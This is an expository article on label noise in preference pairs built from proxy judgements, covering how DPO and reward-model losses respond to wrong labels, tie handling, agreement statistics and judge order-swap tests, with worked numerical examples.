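# Label noise in preference pairs built from proxy quality judgements

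## How preference pairs are built and what they train

A preference pair is a training example made up of two items that respond to the same prompt or query, with a label marking one as better. The better item is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers of language models use these pairs late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Comparisons are convenient at that stage because picking the better of two answers is far easier for people than writing an ideal one. Label noise means errors in these labels. It has become a practical concern because many labels now come from a proxy instead of a person's choice. The proxy is a cheaper measurement that stands in for the quality the developer cares about, and it is sometimes wrong.

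The items are often two answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of human ratings. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. The label records only this preference, not whether the user chose the answer for its correct name, its advice or its greater length.

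The items can also be two documents that a search system found for one query. The label then marks the document that the system should rank higher.

### Document pairs and retrieval-augmented generation

Document pairs typically train the reranker in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of text from an outside collection. *Understand What LLM Needs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally describes three steps in RAG. A retriever turns the query and every document into vectors and selects the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's vector. A reranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, rescores this shortlist and drops the weaker candidates. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, then receives the query and the remaining documents.

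A good document can mean two things here. Relevance is how well a document matches the query, as people or a ranking model judge it. Utility is how much the document improves a given generator's answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as a difference:

utility of a document = accuracy of the answer with the document − accuracy of the answer with no document

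A document can therefore be useful only if the generator lacks the answer, the document is relevant to the query, and the generator can use the document's content.

A preference label based on answer correctness depends on which generator writes the answers. For example, a user asks in what year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. Document A is a short history of the bridge that gives the year, 1937. Document B describes the bridge's orange paint and its towers but gives no date. The generator learned the date during training, so it answers "1937" with either document. A relevance ranking puts A above B, but comparing the two answers for correctness finds no difference. Both documents have a utility of zero, because the generator would have answered correctly without them. A generator that had not learned the date would succeed with A and probably fail with B, and the same comparison would then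 put A first.

Cases like this are common. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) calls a correct answer that no supplied document contains "recall from parametric memory". Parameters are the numbers in which a model stores what it learned. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the supplied text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or to partial clues in the text.

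Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested a harder case, in which memory and text conflict. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and ran the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims still gave the original fact, and within one model family the share tended to rise with model size. Document B involves no such conflict, so Joren and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how often the bridge case arises. Citations do not expose the bridge case, since 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation to a passage in the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested.

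### Where the labels come from

Labels have six usual sources.

| Source of the label | What makes an item the better one |
|---|---|
| Human choice | A person picks it |
| Judge's score | A language model, prompted to score or compare, rates it higher |
| Quality of the generator's answer | The generator writes a better answer from it (documents only) |
| Ranking score | A retriever or reranker places it higher (documents only) |
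| Check against a known answer | It leads to or contains the known answer, and the other item does not |
| Stronger-model assumption | The more capable of two models wrote it (answers only) |

Preference pairs were originally built from human choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning that individual choices vary widely but lean little in any one direction. The main objection to human labels is that they are expensive and slow to collect. Interest in replacing them grew after *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that labels from a language model gave results comparable to human labels in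 summarization and dialogue.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe for judge labels. The developers sampled four answers per prompt and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. The highest-scoring answer was labelled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected. To limit length bias, they dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Judges can also compare two answers directly. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) drew answers from two of 12 models at random and had OpenAI's o3-mini compare them on unsupported statements, completeness, brevity and attribution. People who judged 300 of the pairs by the same procedure agreed with the model on 81%.

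For documents, the developer can take the order from a ranking model or run the generator and look at what it writes. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) compares the two. Its main method gives each candidate document to the generator and stores the resulting answer. A baseline takes pairs from the reranker's current order without running the generator. This needs less compute, but a document near the top of that order may match the query without helping the answer. Running the generator takes a lot of compute at scale. For example, Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank4Gen*, extracted about 990,000 pairs of document sets this way for seven generators. Human labellers could hardly do this job, since they cannot tell which document helps a particular generator without running it.

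When the correct answer is known, the check is simpler because a program can test whether the generator's reply contains it. This yields a pair only when one reply passes and the other fails. Dong and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without each document, and discarded the documents for which both answers were right or both were wrong. About 20% of the training questions remained. When many answers are acceptable, as in translation, an automatic metric can score each candidate against a human reference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

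The cheapest labels require no inspection of the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used model size as a proxy for quality, always choosing a 3-billion-parameter model's answer over that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. This replaced a recipe in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored answers to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. When they had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5%. Models trained on the two sets of labels did about equally well, with benchmark averages of 63.4 for the size rule and 62.9 for GPT-4o. The agreement figure compares one proxy with another, so it doesn't show how often either picked the better answer.

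The assumption that the stronger model gives the better answer is safer when the gap between the models is wide. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports benchmark averages of 83.2 for the larger model and 35.1 for the smaller. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 preference data contain 125,000 pairs labelled by the stronger-model assumption, another 125,000 labelled by a GPT-4.1 judge, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

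### From a label to a training signal

Training needs a formula that connects a label to a score. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a number r, its reward, and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability that one item beats another depends only on the margin, which is the difference between their rewards. Two items with equal rewards each win half the time, a margin of 1 gives the item with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

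A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns such a number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average over all pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Liu and colleagues point out that, for a linear reward, this formula is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. The same formula can train rerankers. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) applies it to pairs of products that a panel of judges compared for a shopping query.

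Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to train the policy, the model that will write the answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the policy close to a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that would be optimal under the penalized objective. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference policy. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels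 in the difference, which leaves

margin = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, more than the rejected answer's.

To see how a wrong label affects such a loss, suppose that bridge document A really is better than B, and that a reranker scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The table shows one training step, with a step size of 1, under a correct label and a reversed one.

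| | Correct label (A chosen) | Reversed label (B chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, chosen minus rejected | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Size of the gradient on each score | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| New score of A | 2.27 | 1.27 |
| New score of B | 0.73 | 1.73 |

The gradient on each score has size σ(−margin), and the step raises the chosen item's score and lowers the rejected item's score by that amount. The correct label widens A's lead, while the reversed label puts B ahead and moves the scores 2.7 times as far, because the gradient grows as the label disagrees more with the current scores. Real training uses much smaller steps and averages over many pairs, so a single wrong label rarely reverses a ranking, but it still pushes the scores in the wrong direction. DPO follows the same rule. Its policy starts equal to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and correct and reversed labels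 initially produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions.

Both losses use only which answer is labelled better, not the size of the difference. If a judge scores two answers 9.0 and 8.9, the pair enters the loss exactly as a pair with scores of 9 and 2 would. A pair labelled from a tiny or accidental difference therefore counts as much as any other.

Geng and colleagues tested how closely a model follows that direction. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1. When they reversed the labels on such pairs, it fell to 1.1. Headings are easy to count, so every label in that experiment was certain. To test general quality, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers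 to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with every label reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. The scores moved in the same directions as the heading counts, but far less. One likely reason is that the smaller model sometimes wrote the better answer, so both the original and the reversed labels were only partly correct.

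## What makes a preference label wrong

A preference label is wrong only relative to a stated reference. In the bridge example, labeling the two documents equally good is wrong if the reference is a relevance ranking, but correct if the reference is how useful the documents are to that generator.

Researchers often call the reference "ground truth", but it is less settled than that term suggests. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data. They point out that the true value may be unknown or disputed, and that researchers often use expert labels on a sample of items in its place. They also warn against taking agreement between labellers as proof of correctness, since labellers can all misread the instructions in the same way.

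Published noise rates mean little on their own. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference data, whether people or language models supplied the labels. Two such figures are comparable only if the studies judged labels against similar references and treated ties the same way.

### Five outcomes

The proxy and the reference can each put A first, put B first or find no difference. The nine combinations fall into five outcomes.

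| | Reference: A better | Reference: no difference | Reference: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proxy: A better** | Agreement | Invented preference | Reversed pair |
| **Proxy: no difference** | Missed preference | Shared tie | Missed preference |
| **Proxy: B better** | Reversed pair | Invented preference | Agreement |

When the verdicts come from numerical scores, the developer also has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. Scores of 9.0 and 8.9 are a tie under a threshold of 0.5 but a preference under a threshold of zero.

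The same division exists in research on machine translation. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared automatic quality scores with expert human scores. They counted the pairs of translations that the two sets of scores ordered the same way, the pairs ordered in opposite ways, and the pairs tied only in the human scores, only in the automatic scores, or in both. For translations from English to German, 53% of pairs had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

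The design of a proxy largely determines which mistakes it can make. Metric-X, which gives decimal scores, tied only 0.7% of the English-German pairs, far fewer than the experts did, so it must have produced a preference where the experts had none in at least 52% of the pairs. A GPT-4 judge with a coarse scale tied 69.6%, more than the experts did, so it must have missed a preference in at least 16%. The stronger-model assumption never produces a tie, so it gives a false preference for every pair that the reference rates equal.

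Developers usually discard pairs that the proxy ties, so a missed preference loses them a training example. An invented preference stays in the data but does not add to the noise rate ε, because a pair with no better item has no wrong direction. A dataset can therefore have a low noise rate and still consist largely of invented preferences.

Some methods use fewer categories. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts each label during training as clean, flipped or tied. The tied category covers pairs of similarly good answers, pairs of similarly bad answers, and pairs on which the model in training shows no clear preference, which depends more on the model than on the answers.

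### Error, ambiguity and a different target

People often use the word "noise" for any disagreement between a proxy and a reference, but the causes differ and so do the remedies.

An error occurs when the proxy incorrectly measures a real difference in the quality it is meant to capture. Suppose a program checks replies about the bridge by searching for "1937". One document leads the generator to write "nineteen thirty-seven", which the program marks wrong. Another leads it to write "1933, not 1937", which the program marks correct. The pair's label is therefore reversed, and a better program would fix it.

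Some errors show up as contradictions in the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a filter that removes pairs whose chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. Such a contradiction proves that the preference or one of the grades is wrong, but not which.

Ambiguity means that the difference is small or that people disagree about it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reviews research on topics such as hate speech, where disagreement often comes from different readings of a text rather than carelessness. Harvey and colleagues distinguish between vague instructions, items that contain too little information, and questions that depend on the labeller's values. Clearer instructions help only if the item contains enough information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labellers have no preference and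 answer only because the task requires it. If their choices serve as the reference, it will include rankings that reflect nobody's preference.

A model's own uncertainty is a weak guide to this kind of disagreement. When Cho and colleagues tested their method on pairs with human labels, the average weight it gave to a tie was only slightly higher when most people called the pair a tie (0.100) than when people were unanimous (0.081).

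A proxy has a different target when it correctly measures something other than what the reference measures. The bridge case is an example if the reference is relevance, because comparing the answers accurately measures utility. (Whether a retrieval system should aim for relevance or utility is a separate dispute.) In another example, from Harvey and colleagues, a language model labels data for a task that was supposed to collect human preferences, so even careful labels would have the wrong source. Measuring more precisely does not help in such cases, and the developer has to change the proxy or the goal.

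Repeating the labelling can help to tell these causes apart. If one person's answers change between occasions, that person may be careless or have no real preference. If each person answers consistently but people disagree with each other, their values probably differ. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this check. They also describe managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, although the tasks were probably unclear.

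Repeating a judgement cannot show whether a proxy is making a systematic error or measuring something else, because both give the same result every time. The difference depends on what the proxy is meant to measure. A judge that is told to assess accuracy but always favours the longer answer makes errors, while a word counter that picks the same answers is correctly measuring length.

### How the chance of an error varies between pairs

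Most mathematical work on noisy preferences assumes that each pair has a true label, which some process flips with a certain probability. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) write this probability as a function of the pair, given its true label. They study simulated robots, so their pairs compare recorded movements instead of answers. Like many such models, theirs leaves out tied pairs and so describes only reversals.

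| Noise model | What the flip probability depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing: it is ε for every pair | A labeller presses the wrong key on 10% of pairs |
| Class-conditional | Whether the first or the second item is better | A labeller too often picks the answer on the left |
| Instance-dependent | The content of the prompt or the items | A judge overrates long answers |

Symmetric and class-conditional flips are random errors, because the content plays no part once the true label is fixed. Instance-dependent flips are systematic errors.

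**Why class-conditional noise becomes symmetric.** In most classification problems the classes mean something, such as "cat" and "dog". In a preference pair the class is only a position. Liang and colleagues observe that swapping the two items also swaps the true label, which makes the two kinds of noise equivalent. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, work out the resulting rate. Let π be the share of pairs whose first item is better, ε₁ the flip probability for those pairs and ε₂ the flip probability for the rest. Swapping a random half of the pairs, together with their labels, gives both positions the same average noise rate:

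ε = π ε₁ + (1 − π) ε₂

In their example, the first item is better in 80% of pairs, ε₁ is zero and ε₂ is 50%. Out of 1,000 pairs, the 800 with a better first item are all labelled correctly, and 100 of the other 200 are labelled wrongly. After the swap, the better item comes first in 500 pairs, 400 from the first group and 100 from the second. Fifty of those 500 pairs have wrong labels, all from the second group, so the error rate is 10%. The rate is the same for the other 500 pairs. The swap does not affect training, because the margin does not depend on which item comes first.

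Randomly swapping the order of the answers makes the average error rates equal in both positions, but the errors are independent of content only if the original order was arbitrary. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. Suppose that GPT-4 comes first in all 1,000 pairs and wrote the better answer in 800 of them. The annotator makes 200 errors, and after the swap the error rate is 20% in both positions. But the annotator is still wrong on every pair in which GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer, and only on those pairs. A model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style, so the error remains systematic. Assuming that the stronger model always wrote the better answer produces the same pattern.

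**Why shuffling does not change instance-dependent noise.** Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the model, and the model's reward margin. They use averages and absolute differences of these features, which stay the same when the answers are swapped. Two long answers are equally tiring to compare in either order, so shuffling them does not change the flip probability.

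If p is the true probability that A beats B, and ε is the flip probability for that pair, the observed probability is

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

If p is 90%, a flip probability of 10% lowers the observed figure to 82%. A flip probability of 50% lowers it to 50%, so the label carries no information. A flip probability of 80% lowers it to 26%, so the label becomes evidence for the opposite order. An average noise rate for the whole dataset can hide all three situations.

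### Fixed flips and close calls

The true gap in quality between the two items matters more than most other features of a pair. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) contrasts two models of label noise. In one, every label flips with a fixed probability ε, as when a labeller slips. In the other, the labeller picks the better item with probability σ(true margin / ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. The table gives the chance of a wrong label under each model.

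| True margin | Fixed flips, ε = 10% | Uncertainty, ω = 1 | Uncertainty, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.7% | 8% |

With ω = 1, the uncertainty model is the Bradley-Terry model, so the standard reward model loss already accounts for many wrong labels on close pairs. Flipping labels at a fixed rate fits this model worst on the clearest pairs. At a margin of 5, for example, Bradley-Terry predicts an error rate of less than 1%, well below a fixed rate of 10%.

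Whether choosing the worse item in a close pair is an error depends on the reference. Im and Li treat such choices as noise. Xu and colleagues treat choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model as the labeller's true intention, and count only later flips as corruption. Choices of the worse item are reversed labels if the goal is to know which item is better, but correct data if the goal is to predict how people choose.

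Uncertainty may also differ between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the margin by a noise scale that depends on the prompt. Doubling both the margin and the scale leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary labels alone cannot show whether two answers are close in quality or people judge that prompt erratically.

Simulations sometimes make the labels on close pairs less accurate than a person's would be. In one of their models, Li and colleagues flip every label whose estimated margin falls below a threshold. A person who could not tell two items apart would guess, and be right half the time. Reversing every label does more harm than guessing because it consistently favours the worse item.

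### Three hard cases

When both answers are wrong, whether a preference label is correct depends on the reference. Suppose the shortest path through a network has length 5, and two answers give paths of length 8 and 11. A verifier fails both, so its results don't support a proxy label that prefers 8. The same label is correct if the reference measures distance from the truth.

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) built such references for four tasks. For example, they counted how many of three blanks an answer filled correctly, or measured the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supported. They then had language models and simple rules pick the less wrong of two wrong answers. Accuracy averaged 55.3%, little better than guessing. The best method, which reached 70.9%, used GPT-4o to score the answers and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps.

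They also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Its share of correct answers still rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, so discarding all such pairs as ties would have thrown away something useful. It is less clear whether the ordering of the answers helped, since the gain did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the labels. Training on pairs with one right and one wrong answer worked considerably better, with an average gain of up to 13.4 points on three of the tasks.

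**Two correct answers in different styles** are a tie for a verifier, so any preference between them is invented. If the reference is what readers like, there may be a real difference. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, takes a middle position on questions with several correct answers. The model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. A single preference label cannot express these requirements. For example, if a prompt asks for a prime number below 10, scores of 3.0 for "7", 2.6 for "2" and 0.5 for "9" would pass, because the gap between the two correct answers (0.4) is smaller than the gap between "2" and "9" (2.1).

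When an answer is correct but its reasoning is faulty, two references can rank a pair in opposite orders without either being misapplied. Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64. One answer crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4. A second divides the top and bottom by 16 and also gets 1/4. The two tie if only the final answer is checked, but the second is better if the reasoning is checked. A third answer also divides by 16 but mistakenly writes 1/3. It ranks below the first on the final answer, but may rank above it under a reference based on sound method, because crossing out digits turns 13/39 into 1/9 when the correct result is 1/3. The developer has to decide which quality the model should learn.

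### Relabelling the Orca DPO pairs

An early public example of these distinctions is Intel's Orca DPO pairs dataset, which contains 12,859 pairs of answers. The original labels were based on the assumption that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always better. Argilla, a maker of data-labelling software, checked this assumption in its tutorial *Clean an existing preference dataset*. Its developers shuffled each pair to avoid favouring a position and had an early GPT-4 Turbo model score both answers.

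The judge gave the rejected answer the higher score in about 2,000 pairs, and the developers swapped those labels. They marked about 4,000 other pairs as ties. Measured against the judge's scores, the original rule had reversed about 16% of the pairs and assigned a preference to about 31% that were ties. The 31% may be slightly too high, because the code also marks a pair as tied when the judge's scores are missing. Without the ties, the share of reversed pairs is about 23%.

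The developers then kept only untied pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 8, and removed questions that closely matched the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This left 5,922 pairs, 54% fewer than before. About 2,900 of the removed pairs had a clear order and failed only the score or overlap test, so the 54% is not a noise rate. Argilla reports that a model trained on the smaller set did better than the same model trained on the full one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrected labels, because the filter also removed ties and low-scoring answers.

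The judge is also a proxy, so the 2,000 swaps are disagreements between two proxies. It scored answers from its own family of models, which may have made it less reliable. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was markedly less accurate when comparing its own wrong answers than when comparing those of other models. Determining which proxy was right about a swapped pair would require an independent check, such as a verified solution to the question.

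## How to measure disagreement between two sets of labels

To measure how often a proxy is wrong, a developer labels a sample of pairs twice, once with the proxy and once with the reference, and counts the five outcomes. The steps are:

1. Draw questions at random and build pairs from them by the same recipe as the training set. If the recipe pairs the best of four answers with the worst, the sample has to do so too, because two answers picked at random are usually closer in quality and harder to order.
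2. Keep the pairs that the recipe would discard as ties. Without them, nobody can see which real differences the proxy misses.
3. Shuffle which item comes first in each pair.
4. Obtain reference labels from people or a program with no access to the proxy's labels, and allow "no difference" as an answer. Have a second person label some of the pairs again, to estimate how often the reference itself is wrong.
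5. Fill in the three-by-three table. Count missing or unreadable verdicts separately instead of treating them as ties, as Argilla's code did.
6. Calculate several statistics, with confidence intervals that treat the question as the unit.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose the reference orders 800 of 1,000 pairs. On these, the proxy agrees 520 times, picks the other item 120 times and finds no difference 160 times. The reference finds no difference in the remaining 200 pairs, of which the proxy orders 110 and ties 90. After shuffling, the table should look about like this:

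| | Reference: A better | Reference: no difference | Reference: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proxy: A better** | 260 | 55 | 60 | 375 |
| **Proxy: no difference** | 80 | 90 | 80 | 250 |
| **Proxy: B better** | 60 | 55 | 260 | 375 |
| **Total** | 400 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |

A training set would keep the 750 pairs that the proxy orders. Of these, 69.3% have the correct label, 16% are reversed and 14.7% are invented preferences. The noise rate ε is 18.75% rather than 16% because its denominator includes only the 640 pairs that both the proxy and the reference order.

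The next table gives the usual statistics. C stands for agreements (520), D for reversed pairs (120), M for missed preferences (160), I for invented preferences (110), S for shared ties (90) and N for all pairs. The last column shows what happens if the proxy labels 180 more pairs as ties, 100 that it had ordered correctly and 80 that it had reversed.

| Statistic | Formula | Value | With 180 more ties |
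|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | D / (C + D) | 18.75% | 8.7% |
| Kendall's tau-a | (C − D) / N | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (C − D) / √[(C + D + I)(C + D + M)] | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Goodman-Kruskal gamma | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Three-way accuracy | (C + S) / N | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.40 | 0.29 |

"Chance" in the last row is the accuracy that two unrelated labellers would reach if they used each verdict as often as the proxy and the reference do. Here it is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.35, so kappa is (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.40.

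### What each statistic hides

The reversal rate and gamma give the same information, since gamma equals 1 minus twice the reversal rate. Both exclude the 360 pairs that are tied in the proxy labels, the reference labels or both.

Kendall (1945), in *The Treatment of Ties in Ranking Problems*, compared the two ways of handling ties behind tau-a and tau-b, which other statisticians had derived. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain what each assumes. Tau-a measures how accurately an observer recovers a true ranking that has no ties. A tie counts as a failure to decide, and the score equals the average over all ways of breaking the observer's ties. In the example, randomly breaking the ties in the 160 missed preferences would add about 80 agreements and 80 reversals, which leaves C − D at 400. Tau-b measures agreement between two observers when neither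 is known to be right, so each may leave pairs tied.

Tau-a is hard to interpret when the reference contains ties. In the example, a perfect proxy would score only 0.80, because 200 pairs have no order to recover. Tau-b would give that proxy a score of 1, but its formula leaves out shared ties, so a proxy gets no credit for recognizing that two items are equally good. Urbano and Marrero quote Kendall's remark that a tie can mean either that the items are the same or that the observer cannot tell them apart. They leave for future work the first case, in which the observer ought to report a tie.

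Three-way accuracy is the share of pairs on which two sets of labels agree, with a tie counted as a third possible label. Deutsch and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as "pairwise accuracy" for judging translation metrics, and illustrated it with six items whose true scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric correctly ties the first four items but swaps the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores the items 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks one item above the other in six pairs that are actually tied. Gamma is 0.78 for the first metric and 1.0 for the second, while tau-b is nearly the same for both (0.78 and 0.77). Three-way accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

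Three-way accuracy has two weaknesses. It penalizes a missed preference as much as a reversed pair, although only the reversed pair enters the training set. It also depends on how common ties are. On the English-German data, where 53% of pairs have equal human scores, a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 0.534, and the best real metric scored 0.605. The dummy would score only 0.20 in the 1,000-pair example.

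Kappa corrects for chance, but it depends on the order of the items within each pair. If the reference's preferred item always came first, chance agreement would rise to 0.51 and kappa would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, even though every verdict stayed the same. Shuffling the items within each pair removes this problem.

Deutsch and colleagues also split accuracy into precision and recall. For ordered pairs, precision is the share of the proxy's preferences that are correct (520 of 750, or 69.3%), and recall is the share of the reference's preferences that the proxy reproduces (520 of 800, or 65%). For ties, precision is 90 of 250 (36%) and recall is 90 of 200 (45%). Precision on ordered pairs matters most for training because it is the share of correct labels among the pairs the developer would keep.

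### How dropping ties flatters a proxy

If ties are left out, the example's proxy has an accuracy of 81%, although it finds the better item in only 65% of the pairs that have one. The more cautious version would reach 91%, while its recall drops from 65% to 52.5%. Its accuracy is higher only because it gives no preference on hard pairs, not because it measures quality better. It is more useful as a filter for training data in one respect, since only 7% of the pairs it keeps are reversed. But the share of invented preferences rises to 19.3%, and the training set shrinks from 750 pairs to 570.

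Averaging a correlation over queries can silently drop queries whose items are all tied. If a proxy gives every item for a query the same score, tau-b for that query is zero divided by zero, and software usually leaves the query out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised one metric's average tau-b considerably by rounding its scores into a few wide buckets, which tied the items that were hardest to order. On the original scores, the metric MaTESe appeared to beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 source sentences against 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296. A proxy based on answer correctness has the same problem, because a generator that can already answer a query gets it right whichever document it is given, so every document receives the same score. The average should therefore be reported with the number of queries it covers.

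Penalizing the proxy's ties as heavily as reversals creates the opposite incentive, to avoid ties. Under one such formula, MaTESe's score rose from −0.46 to about 0.15 when Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random.

### The order-swap test

Some judges never report a tie because the prompt forces them to choose. The order-swap test shows which of those choices depend on position. The judge compares each pair twice, with the items in opposite orders, and the pair counts as tied if the judge picks a different item the second time.

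In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four small open models acting as relevance judges. They used two public search collections in which people had graded passages from 0 to 3. For each query, they sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then sampled 20 pairs from each combination of two groups, so the human grades gave an order for every pair.

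| Outcome | Range over four models and two collections |
|---|---|
| Judge agrees with people in both orders | 50% to 61% |
| Verdict changes with the order (tie) | 24% to 45% |
| Judge picks the worse passage in both orders | 4% to 10% |
| Accuracy after dropping ties | 85% to 93% |

The lowest tie rate is probably a misprint for 30%, since that model's three outcomes otherwise add up to only 94%. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable, swapping their order changed nearly a third of the verdicts.

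The changed verdicts were mostly not random guesses. A judge that guessed at random would pick the worse passage in both orders (a consistent error) for a quarter of pairs and change its verdict (a tie) for half, giving one consistent error for every two ties. Qwen-3-8B had one for every 11 ties on the 2019 collection. It seems to have chosen by position when it could not tell the passages apart. Most of these ties could not be identified by low confidence, since about 75% of tied pairs across the models had a confidence above 0.95 in both orders.

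Asking the judge only once would record these ties as ordinary labels. When the items are shuffled, a choice based on position is right half the time. For Qwen-3-8B on that collection, about 27% of single-order labels would be reversed, which is the 4% that were wrong in both orders plus half of the 45% that changed with the order. After the swap test removes the ties, about 7% of the remaining labels are reversed. The test doubles the number of judge calls and discards almost half the pairs.

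The test cannot detect an error that stays the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer passages. This design also could not measure invented preferences, because it contained no pairs that people had graded equal. Invented preferences may be common, since the same models, when grading passages one at a time on the four-point scale, rated 45% to 67% of them higher than people had and only 5% to 12% lower.

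### Resampling questions for confidence intervals

Yu and colleagues' design draws up to 60 pairs from each query. These pairs are not independent, because all share the query and many share a passage. If the judge misunderstands the query, it may get most of them wrong.

Correlation between reversals within a question widens the confidence interval. In the 1,000-pair example, 12% of pairs are reversed. If every pair were independent, the 95% interval would be about 12% plus or minus 2.0 percentage points. If the pairs instead come from 100 questions with ten pairs each, and reversals within a question have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. This widens the interval to plus or minus 3.4 points, about the same precision as 360 independent pairs would give.

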